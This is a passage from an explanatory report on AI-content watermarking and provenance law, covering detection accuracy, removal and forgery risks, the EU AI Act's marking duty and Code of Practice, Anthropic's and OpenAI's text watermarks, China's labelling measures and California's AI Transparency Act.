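That could help an investigator examine one important picture, but it would work badly as a filter. Suppose a platform checks a million unmarked pictures, and one in 1,000 once had a watermark. The software would catch about 850 of those and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one alert in 13 would be correct. The software also needs examples of each removal method, so it might miss a new method.

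### People who never try

Most people who share an AI picture probably don't care whether it has a watermark, so in their case it matters more whether the mark survives cropping, compression and reposting. The evidence on this is much better. *Hide&Seek* (2026) tested several watermarks after ordinary image manipulation. Some became harder to detect, and cropping alone removed one. But watermarks tied to the broader content of a picture, rather than its fine detail, were still detectable in nearly every case. One of these was a version of the watermark that the fifth-placed contestants had removed from all 150 pictures.

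So a watermark that fails completely against experts can still work against almost everyone else. These results come from laboratories, though, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many watermarks survive a month of reposting on real social networks.

Some ordinary users want to remove the marks. Within days of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, developers were offering tools to strip them from Claude's text. By August 13, one project on the code-sharing site GitHub had over 4,500 stars, which work like bookmarks, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026). By August 19, a project had passed 14,000, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026).

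Many of these tools probably don't work. SC Media found that they often delete metadata or hidden characters, and Claude's text watermark uses neither. One developer admitted that the text-rewriting feature didn't work yet. Users couldn't check whether the watermark was still there, because Anthropic had not released a detector.

Anthropic has since given regulators, journalists, educational organisations and some others access to its detector, but most people still couldn't check a text in late November, according to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026).

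### Forgery and false attribution

Some forgeries don't require breaking the watermark. Because a text watermark survives light editing, a forger can take a marked answer from Claude and insert an insult or a "not". In a 200-word text under the half-vocabulary scheme, inserting one word disturbs only two choices, so the detection score hardly changes. The detector would attribute to Claude a statement it never wrote. A more robust watermark makes this easier, because the forger can change more of the text without losing the mark.

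An image forger would like to add the watermark to a genuine photograph. Systems such as SynthID-Image add their pattern to a finished picture, so the same software could mark a photograph as well as it marks an AI image. Preventing this depends partly on who can use the software. Gowal and colleagues suggest giving the software only to trusted customers and limiting how often anyone can query the detector.

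In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (2024), security specialists Gleichauf and Geer expect governments to put considerable effort into forging watermarks so that their own output appears to come from an enemy. They also worry that if someone steals the secret behind a watermark, people may unknowingly go on trusting forged marks. Once the theft is discovered, every older mark that relied on the same secret becomes doubtful too.

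It is hard to say how often forgery would succeed. The NeurIPS contest measured only removal, and the overwriting tests in *WARP* checked whether the first mark survived, not whether a forged one would fool a company's own detector. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that text watermarks are vulnerable to forgery but describe the problem as an area of ongoing research.

A watermark can also falsely attribute human writing to AI when nobody has forged it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could put an AI mark on a release its staff wrote by having Claude tidy or translate it. Tidying may leave too little of a mark to detect, but translation won't. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it will hand in a fully marked text. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote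 from text that Claude heavily edited.

The statistics could make such a mistake worse. A figure of one in a billion covers only the odds of a coincidence, but a teacher who hears it may conclude that the student is almost certainly guilty. The teacher still wouldn't know whether Claude came up with the argument or translated it, or whether the student was allowed to use Claude. The student may also be unable to check the result, since a university can apply for access to Anthropic's detector but an individual student currently can't.

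A missed mark usually leaves people about as well informed as they would be without watermarks, whereas a false attribution gives them a new reason to disbelieve an honest person. For decisions about individuals, such as punishing a student or dismissing a journalist's photograph, false attribution is probably the more serious error. A missed mark can be worse when a fake video appears shortly before an election, because that one error could mislead millions of people. A provider can't choose one threshold that suits both cases, so it would make more sense for a detector to report the strength of the evidence than a yes or no.

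## The European Union's marking requirement

The European Union has made AI watermarks compulsory even though a skilled attacker can remove every one that researchers have tested thoroughly. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies that provide systems for generating text, pictures, sound or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

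The marking must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers can take into account the cost, the type of content and the state of the art, so a provider whose watermark fails hasn't necessarily broken the law.

The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Ball (2026) notes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the existing systems included most of the chatbots and image generators people were using that summer.

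The AI Act sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. No authority seems to have announced a fine by early December, but the duty had only just begun to apply to most systems.

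### Two marks for pictures, one for text

The AI Act doesn't name a marking technique. The details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which six independent experts drafted. The final version came out on June 10, 2026, so companies had less than eight weeks to study it before the marking duty began.

A company that signs the Code must mark pictures, sound and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text inside a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document, also needs both. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but anything over 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) must have a watermark.

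A provider may also keep a record of its output and search it later. Aaronson worried that this alternative to watermarking would threaten users' privacy. Under the Code, these records are optional and can't replace the marks.

Signatories also have to protect existing marks. If a user uploads a picture that already has AI metadata, the system should keep the metadata where it can. The provider's terms must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, although a provider of open-source models only has to mention this as good practice in the documentation. The terms don't have to forbid removing watermarks.

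Signatories to the Code may not offer or promote tools whose purpose is to get around the marks. This is much narrower than the American ban on DVD-copying tools, which applied to everyone. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes a tool by the developer Guillaume Meyer meant to remove Claude's watermark. The Code doesn't bind a developer who hasn't signed it. It probably also lets signatories offer general-purpose models that can paraphrase a text or reconstruct a picture, because those models aren't made for removing marks.

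### No pass mark for robustness

The Code lists everyday changes that the marks should survive. These include compression, cropping, screenshots and filming a screen for pictures and video, and swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back for text. Providers must also test their marks against deliberate attacks, but each provider decides which attacks are realistic for its own system.

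The Code doesn't specify what share of marks must survive. Until there are recognised benchmarks, companies can rely on documented internal tests, which authorities may review. According to a study for the European Commission (2026), published in May, existing techniques for marking text are promising.

OpenAI's results for its text watermark, textGrain, show how far a mark can fall short of that list. OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

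Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 letters of about 150 words, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. If those 100 are unedited, the detector catches about 80 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. If the senders changed a quarter of the words and the 17% rate applies, it catches only 17 and still wrongly flags 9, so about a third of its alerts are false.

OpenAI's watermark could still be lawful, since the company says the watermark matched or outperformed the alternatives it was tested against. An authority could easily show that a provider adds no watermark, but it would be much harder to show that a weak watermark breaks the law, because the provider could argue that nobody knows how to make a better one.

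A fixed pass mark would have made the rule easier to enforce. But if the experts had set it high, every text watermark might have failed, and a low one would have given companies little reason to improve. The current approach risks letting providers settle for the watermark that causes them the least trouble, much as Adobe held out for a banknote detector that rarely bothered its customers.

### Who can use the detectors

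A mark is useful only if people can check for it, so signatories must also provide a free detector. The detector must be available to the general public if they may see the system's output. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run.

Free-form text is the exception. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a provider can limit the detector to verified experts, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. The restriction is meant to last only until more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but it has no end date.

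Both Anthropic and OpenAI use this exception. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Aaronson, who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

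Restricting the text detectors is probably right for now. A teacher with an unreliable detector could do a lot of harm, and the example of the 1,000 letters shows how quickly false alerts can build up. But the people most likely to be harmed by a false result cannot check it. The Code partly addresses this by letting anyone who runs a check download a signed copy of the result. A student accused of cheating could ask the university for that copy, and an independent expert could then repeat the check.

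Detectors for pictures and sound are public, but they have problems too. The news site Indicator tested tools from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that the tools needed work. Even a perfect detector helps only people who think to use it. Ball points out that a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

The Code encourages providers to work with social networks and messaging services to build detectors into their services, and encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. Neither measure is compulsory.

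### Public detectors and attackers

Public detectors leave watermarks open to detector access attacks, and some of the Code's rules make these attacks easier.

Providers can offer the detector as an online service, as downloadable software, or as a public specification that anyone can implement. With downloadable software, an attacker can run as many tests as they like in private, as pirates could with a Blu-ray player that checked for Cinavia. With an online service, the provider can at least count the requests.

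The Code encourages but doesn't require providers to limit the rate of requests. Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries and the provider allows 100 a day per account. The attack would take more than three months with one account, or a day with 100 accounts. Journalists, researchers and the other expert groups must have free access with no limit on volume, so an attacker could also try to pose as one of them or steal a login.

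The privacy rules may also make attacks harder to detect. The provider must delete a submitted picture immediately after checking it, and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. A thousand slightly different versions of one picture would be an obvious sign of an attack, but a provider that can't keep the pictures may not notice them. It might be able to keep a short numerical summary of each picture instead, if regulators accept that as minimal data.

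Detailed results also help attackers. The Code lets a detector report how much of a picture AI has changed and where. An honest user would find this more informative than a yes or no, but an attacker could use it to see which edits are working. Automatic replies may have helped entrants in the music industry's 2000 contest in the same way.

These weaknesses probably matter less than they seem. The winners of the 2024 removal contest stripped about 96% of the watermarks even though they could check their results only five times a day. An expert with the right software doesn't need thousands of queries, so hiding an image watermark detector from the public would give only modest protection and make the detector much less useful. Rate limits are still worth having, because they hinder less skilled attackers and barely affect ordinary users.

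The Code also requires a provider's replacement detector to recognise content that the provider marked earlier. Old AI pictures will therefore stay detectable, but the new detector will also accept forgeries of the old watermark.

### Connecting the detectors

At present, someone who wants to check a picture may have to try several companies' detectors. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027, and the Code gives them three main options:

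- a standard way to pass a query to other companies' detectors and interpret their answers
- a publicly readable sign in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories, which any other signatory can join.

They can also use another method that works about as well. Metadata already has a common standard, so this deadline concerns watermarks.

The public sign would save the most effort, because a checker could go straight to the right detector. But anyone who can read the sign can probably remove it, and might be able to copy it onto a genuine photograph. If someone removed the sign, the real watermark would still be there, but the checker would have to try every detector.

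Trying many detectors also increases false alarms. If ten text detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and their errors are independent, about one human-written text in ten will set off at least one of them. Providers could reduce false alarms by using stricter thresholds, but their detectors would then miss more AI-written text.

### Who has signed and why

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 on November 18, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. (A separate section covers organisations that use AI systems and have to put visible labels on deepfakes and some published text.)

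The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI output carries a mark, because that depends mainly on a few very large providers. The provider section's signatories also include Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, and companies that only sell marking or detection tools can sign it. Some well-known developers are not on the list of signatories.

Signing the Code gives a company a clearer way to show that it obeys the law. The European Commission says on its page about the Code that enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and promises them more legal certainty and less paperwork. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, expected signatories to benefit from a presumption of compliance once the Commission approved the Code, which it has since done. Such a presumption can't be absolute because, according to the Code, following it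 isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

Companies that don't sign are still bound by Article 50. They can use other methods, but they have to persuade the authorities that those methods meet the law's four requirements. So signing has few disadvantages for a large company that intends to comply anyway. A company that hopes nobody will check gains much less by signing, because it would have to provide a detector and documented tests that make its failures easier to find.

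### Anthropic marks worldwide, OpenAI mainly in the EU

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, but they apply their text watermarks very differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text from its own products | marked worldwide | marked for eligible users in the EU |
| Text that other companies generate through its API | marked worldwide | marked only if the customer switches it on |
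| Start | August 2026 for new models, older ones added later | announced on October 5, 2026, then introduced over several weeks |
| Text detector | eligible organisations | approved researchers and expert organisations |

An API is the connection through which other companies build a model into their own products.

Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. By December 3 its list of models with text watermarks had 19 entries, including Claude Opus 3, which dates from 2024.

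OpenAI is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" (quoted in Rijo) because it wants room to learn from real use. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and says views about its benefits are still developing. The EU rollout covers ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the rollout includes code as well as prose.

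OpenAI's approach spares most users a watermark the law doesn't require for them. But text crosses borders easily. If someone in the United States uses ChatGPT to write fake reviews of a hotel in Rome, the reviews will probably carry no watermark when people in Italy read them.

The API setting may be a bigger gap. A small company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model is a provider under the AI Act and has to mark the chatbot's output itself. OpenAI lets these customers decide how watermarking fits their own obligations, and some of them may not know they have any. The Code encourages model developers to help such companies by adding watermarks at the model level, but doesn't require it. Anthropic's customers get the text watermark automatically.

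### Complaints about proofreading and style

One of the two main complaints about Anthropic's announcement in August was that the watermark marks more than the law requires. Stan (2026) writes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the AI Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and that the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Claude can still watermark its corrections, because a watermark built into the model can't distinguish a correction from a first draft.

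Anthropic replies that light corrections may leave too little of the watermark to detect. That is a good answer for a few corrected commas, but it is less convincing when a writer asks Claude to polish every sentence, because the result could carry a clear mark even though the ideas and argument are the writer's own.

Stan also sees a contradiction in the rules, because a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it, while an email that Claude has proofread gets a watermark. But labeling and watermarking are separate duties. Readers can see a label, while a watermark is invisible and matters only if somebody with access to the detector looks for it. The AI-written article should have a watermark too, and a much stronger one than the email's.

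The second complaint was that watermarking makes writing worse. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a tool should never sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where a text came from.

Anthropic rejected the claim that watermarks degrade writing. It cited Google's large test, in which Gemini users rated marked and unmarked answers almost identically, and said its own tests had found no effect on creativity or readability. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected the claim too. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) criticizes the EU rule but notes that Google already appeared to be doing something similar with Gemini's output. If watermarks noticeably spoiled prose, Gemini's users would probably have complained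 before Claude's did.

So the complaint about quality is probably wrong for ordinary use. But no test can prove that the watermark causes no loss at all, which is the standard Daring Fireball sets. Anthropic invited that standard by stating flatly, in both its August article and its support page, that the watermark doesn't affect quality. The tests support only the weaker claim, also in the August article, that there is no "practical impact".

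### Why text watermarks needed a law

A text watermark does little for the company that adds it, because it mainly benefits teachers, editors and readers, who may not be the company's customers.

OpenAI's history fits this explanation. It had a working prototype in 2022 but still hadn't released it two years later. The company said then that people could easily get around the watermark by translating the text or rewriting it with another model, according to The Decoder (2024). It also worried about unfairness to people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language. Both objections were reasonable and still apply to the watermark OpenAI introduced in 2026, so the law explains the timing better than any technical breakthrough does.

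OpenAI was more willing to mark images than text. It started attaching signed metadata to images from DALL·E 3, an earlier image generator, and in May 2026 it began adding SynthID watermarks to its images too. Marks are more reliable in images than in text and cause fewer problems for honest users, although by 2026 the company also knew that the EU's marking requirement was coming.

Other image generators were slower to mark their output. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found that only a minority of the widely used image generators it examined did so adequately before the duty applied. Indicator reports that some companies publicly committed to watermarks only after the EU and Californian laws took effect.

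Google is an exception because it was watermarking Gemini's text before it had to. It also runs a search engine and YouTube, so it has its own uses for a signal that identifies AI content. Susser and colleagues would expect this of a company that owns both a generator and a platform.

A law can also help providers that are willing to mark their output but fear losing customers to a rival that doesn't. Within the EU, Anthropic and OpenAI now have the same duty. Elsewhere, Claude's text carries a watermark by default and ChatGPT's doesn't. If enough customers care about the difference, Anthropic will have a commercial reason to find a way to limit its watermark to the EU.

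## Duties on platforms, model hosts and cameras in China and California

The EU requires AI providers to mark their output but does not require social networks to look for the marks. China has required platforms to check uploads for marks since September 2025, and California will require large platforms to do so from January 2027. California's law will also apply to websites that offer AI models for download and, from 2028, to camera makers.

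### Visible and hidden labels in China

China's labelling measures cover text, pictures, sound, video and virtual scenes. They fill in the details of broader rules from 2022, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. The measures took effect on September 1, 2025, along with a binding technical standard, which is translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

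Many AI services must add a label that people can see or hear. A picture needs a conspicuous notice, a video needs one on its opening screen or around the player, and a recording can have a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm. Any file the user downloads must also include the label.

Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with their name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures only encourage them to add a watermark, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A screenshot therefore removes the only hidden label that China requires and keeps the visible one, which anyone can crop out.

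A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, but it must then keep logs for at least six months. Investigators could probably use the reference number to find the log entry and identify the user, much as police used a printer's serial number.

Before accepting an app, app stores must also ask whether it offers generative AI and, if it does, check the developer's labelling materials.

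### Confirmed, declared and suspected content

A Chinese platform has to sort AI uploads into three groups and show viewers a different notice for each:

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares that it is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
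| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

The "suspected" group in China's rules is meant to cover AI content whose metadata has been stripped. A film player that looked for the Cinavia watermark would play any file without one, but a Chinese platform must label an upload with no metadata as suspected if it detects other signs of AI. The measures don't specify how good that detection has to be.

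Platforms that guess from traces will make mistakes. Suppose a platform examines a million uploads that have no metadata or declaration, and 50,000 of them are synthetic. If its software catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will put the notice on 40,000 synthetic uploads and 9,500 genuine ones. About one notice in five would be wrong. The platform also writes information about the content into the file, so a genuine photograph could still be marked as suspect when it is posted on other sites.

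Someone could also abuse the "declared" group to discredit a real photograph, by reposting it and declaring that AI made it. The measures forbid maliciously fabricating labels, but a platform would have trouble telling a malicious declaration from an honest one.

### Enforcement in China

China's measures ban anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing the labels, and from providing tools to do so. The EU's Code of Practice restricts such tools only for companies that sign it. However, the Chinese measures set no penalties of their own and leave regulators to apply existing laws.

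Large companies responded quickly. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among those that introduced labels, disclaimers or detection tools. Zhipu's chatbot shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. Regulators had prepared for the measures with a three-month campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025.

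Platforms can punish users without going to court. In March 2025, a spokesperson for one platform told China Daily (2025) that it already added labels to undeclared AI posts and showed them to fewer people. It could also suspend the accounts that posted them. For someone who earns a living from posts, losing viewers may matter more than a small fine.

These reports show that companies built the features, but not how often the features work. Regulators do not seem to have published the number of companies they have penalised under the measures, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of Chinese platforms.

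### California's duty on AI providers

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A 2025 law, AB 853, delayed the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, to match the EU's AI Act, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis. AB 853 also added the duties on platforms, model hosts and camera makers.

Eight weeks after the start date, the governor signed another amendment, SB 1000, which took effect at once. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes:

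| | From August 2, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those with over a million monthly users | Any whose system is publicly accessible in California |
| Hidden disclosure | Required | Required, and must show whether AI created or altered the content |
| Visible disclosure | Provider must offer it as an option | No requirement |
| Free checking tool | The provider's own | The provider's own or a suitable third party's |
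| Provider learns that a licensee has disabled the mark | Must revoke the licence within 96 hours | Must end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours |

California's duty to mark AI output covers pictures, sound and video but not text, so it does not require the kind of text watermark that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced for the EU.

The hidden disclosure must give the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation, and a unique identifier. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. C2PA metadata alone doesn't fit that description, but TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points to a more durable version that adds an invisible watermark or a fingerprint.

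Early compliance with the checking-tool rule looks poor. Ten days after the act took effect, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors. However, the law may not have covered all 13 companies.

### Visible labels and minor edits

SB 1000's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that anything unlabeled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where a picture came from. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes both positions.

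The experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues support Becker's concern, although the effect they found was small. But dropping the visible option will not remove the problem, because from January large platforms will have to make hidden disclosures visible to users.

SB 1000 also makes it slightly harder to discredit a real photograph with a trivial AI edit, because providers no longer have to mark pictures that their systems have only cropped, resized, sharpened or adjusted for colour. This protects photographers who use AI to brighten a picture, but an attacker can still get a real photograph marked by asking for a slightly bigger change.

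Disability Rights California told the committee that marking the speech of people who talk through AI voice tools could misrepresent it as synthetic and reveal a disability. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until January 1, 2029. After that, the hidden disclosure must indicate that the system is assistive. This makes it clearer that a person chose the words, but it also makes the disability easier to discover.

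### Licensees and penalties

A developer that licenses its model to companies building their own products must tell them about their duties under the act. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the developer can end the licence or send a notice giving the licensee 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither or fails to report, the developer must inform the state's attorney general.

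Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), developers do not have to monitor licensees, so those that don't will rarely have anything to report.

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation for providers, large platforms and camera makers, with each day counted as a separate violation. If courts counted only days, a provider that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is very little for a large AI company. The text leaves unclear whether each unmarked picture could also count as a violation. If it could, the penalty for 10,000 pictures would be $50 million.

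Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for these penalties. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) confirms that private individuals cannot sue, so someone harmed by an unmarked deepfake has to persuade one of those officials to take up the case.

### Court challenges and federal pre-emption

Nobody seems to have challenged the AI Transparency Act in court, but the federal government opposes state AI laws in general. President Trump signed an executive order against them on December 11, 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *A New Baseline for Generative AI Disclosure*. Pillsbury's *New California AI laws* describes the order as a strategy to limit, challenge and possibly pre-empt state AI laws. The order does not repeal California's act, which took effect eight months later.

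Courts have ruled differently on two related California laws. A judge struck down one that required platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. Best Lawyers reports that the ruling rested partly on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. A court refused to block the other, which makes AI developers disclose information about their training data, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*. The AI developer xAI has appealed that decision.

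California's duties on platforms are probably more vulnerable to legal challenge than its duties on AI providers, because the election law also regulated platforms. But a court might well find AB 853 easier to accept, because it only requires platforms to read standard data and display it, while the election law required them to judge whether a post was deceptive.

### Large platforms from 2027

From January 1, 2027, the California rules will cover social networks, file-sharing sites and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will also cover messaging services of that size if users can send something to more than 100 people at once.

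A platform will have to detect provenance data, which is standardised information about where content came from and how it has changed. It must show users whether the data identifies an AI system or a camera, and let them inspect the details. It must not knowingly strip the data, and AB 2713, a 2026 amendment, extends this rule to files that users download from the platform (CalMatters, 2026).

The same amendment lets platforms offer a download of the provenance data alone. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, copyright owners had worried that the earlier wording would encourage piracy by letting users download the content itself. The data must be in a format that users can't easily attach to unrelated content, which should make forgery a little harder.

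*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions a ban on deleting digital watermarks. This probably refers to AB 2713, whose ban applies only to large platforms. If so, an individual who removes a watermark at home does not violate the ban.

In California, platforms can ignore any mark that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard. This may exclude a company's own watermark, so the duty will mainly concern C2PA metadata. If someone uploads a screenshot of a picture instead of the original file, the platform may have nothing it must detect. Platforms in China must label such a picture if they notice other traces of AI. Platforms following California's rule will miss more synthetic pictures but should mislabel fewer real photographs as AI-generated.

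### What a model host has to know

From January 1, 2027, a website that offers AI models for download must not "knowingly make available" one that doesn't add the required disclosures. AB 853 doesn't define "knowingly" or require hosts to test models.

A host would probably be in breach only if it knew that a particular model was on its site and did not add the disclosures. A letter from the attorney general with test results should be enough to establish that the host knew. Knowing only that some of its models don't add disclosures probably would not be enough, although a court might be less forgiving of a host that deliberately avoided finding out.

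This standard is reasonable for a site with thousands of models, since the site can't easily run each one to see what it adds to a picture. But it also gives hosts a reason not to check. China avoids this problem by making app stores ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and check their labelling materials. California could have required hosts to ask uploaders the same question about their models.

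SB 1000 probably widened the host rule when it removed the million-user threshold for providers. Before that, a host could have argued that a little-known developer's model did not have to add disclosures. The penalty is still weak. The clause that counts each day as a separate violation does not mention hosts, so a host might owe only $5,000 for offering an unmarked model all year.

### Tests of whether platforms keep and show marks

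In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with their default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was AI-generated, according to the AI Incident Database. A test of one video can't establish how often platforms fail, but the result suggests that stripping metadata was normal.

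Indicator ran a larger audit that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, whose owners had all promised to label such content. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat in March 2026, with more than 200 pictures and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

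| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Most of these figures are better than the 2025 average, but the two audits may have used different mixes of tools, so the difference does not prove that the platforms improved.

Whether a platform labelled an AI-generated post depended heavily on which company's generator made it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every post made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. If OpenAI, Google and Meta's tools each made a third of the posts, YouTube must have labelled only about a quarter of those from Google and Meta, even though Google owns YouTube. Instagram, whose owner Meta also has an image generator, did worst. So even if a company with both a generator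 and a platform wants the information in a watermark, as Susser and colleagues expected, it may not label posts reliably.

Some marks disappear before a file reaches a platform. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that Sora videos kept their credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". A person could remove the mark this way without meaning to, and a rule against stripping marks would not prevent that.

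The research group AI Forensics examined search results on TikTok and Instagram rather than posting its own test files. About half the TikTok posts with synthetic pictures had an AI label. On Instagram, the group found only 13 such posts, three of which (23%) were labeled.

All these tests took place before California's platform duties began, so they measure what companies do voluntarily. Repeating Indicator's audit in 2027 would show whether the law changes what they do. Testing Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, would be just as useful, because Douyin already has to check uploads.

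### Cameras that certify real photographs

California will also require makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to support provenance data in devices first produced for sale in the state from January 1, 2028. By default, the device must record its manufacturer, model and version, and the time, as far as this is technically feasible and follows a common standard. Under the plan, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, AI developers disclose that content is "fake", device makers disclose that it is "real", and platforms show users both disclosures.

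Camera credentials are certifying marks, like a banknote's security features, so a deceiver has to forge them rather than remove them. They also don't depend on AI providers' cooperation, because a picture from a model that doesn't watermark its output will still lack a camera's signature.

The main weakness of signing cameras is a reversed form of the analogue hole. Someone can show an AI picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The credentials will correctly record that a camera took the photograph, and viewers may conclude that the scene was real. Information about focus or distance could help expose the trick, but California doesn't require cameras to record it.

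### Cost, privacy and unsigned photographs

Nobody seems to have published good figures on how much signing adds to the price of a camera. The cost is probably small for an expensive phone, and Google added C2PA credentials to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025 without being legally required to, according to Fortune's *Big Tech’s C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025). It could matter more for a cheap voice recorder, which California's law also covers. The law limits the cost by exempting older devices. A failed 2024 bill, described in LegiScan's *CA AB3211*, would have required manufacturers to offer updates for cameras people already owned, where feasible.

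Privacy is a more serious objection, because credentials can show who made a photograph as well as how, which could endanger someone who films the police or leaks evidence of a crime. The data California requires cameras to include doesn't contain the owner's name or the device's serial number, so it reveals less than a printer's yellow dots. Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information either. But if each camera signs with its own permanent key, anyone who can read the signatures could link all the photographs it takes, and identifying who took one might reveal who took the rest. Manufacturers can avoid this by changing keys often or sharing them among many devices, and users should be able to turn the credentials off.

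Photographers who turn off their camera's signature risk having genuine photographs doubted if people become suspicious of unsigned ones. That suspicion is more justified when a larger share of genuine photographs is signed. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are synthetic and none of those has a camera's signature. An unsigned picture then has a 43% chance of being genuine if a quarter of the genuine photographs are signed, but only about a 5% chance if 95% are.

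For the first few years after 2028, people will be able to infer very little from a missing signature, because most cameras in use will be older models. Later they may be able to infer a lot, which will be hardest on people with old phones and anyone with a photograph from before the rule. California will require platforms to show whether a picture has provenance data, but not to put a warning on unsigned pictures. It would be safer to present a missing signature as missing information than as a sign of fakery, although some viewers will probably assume the picture is fake anyway.

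## Open-weight models and providers that do not mark

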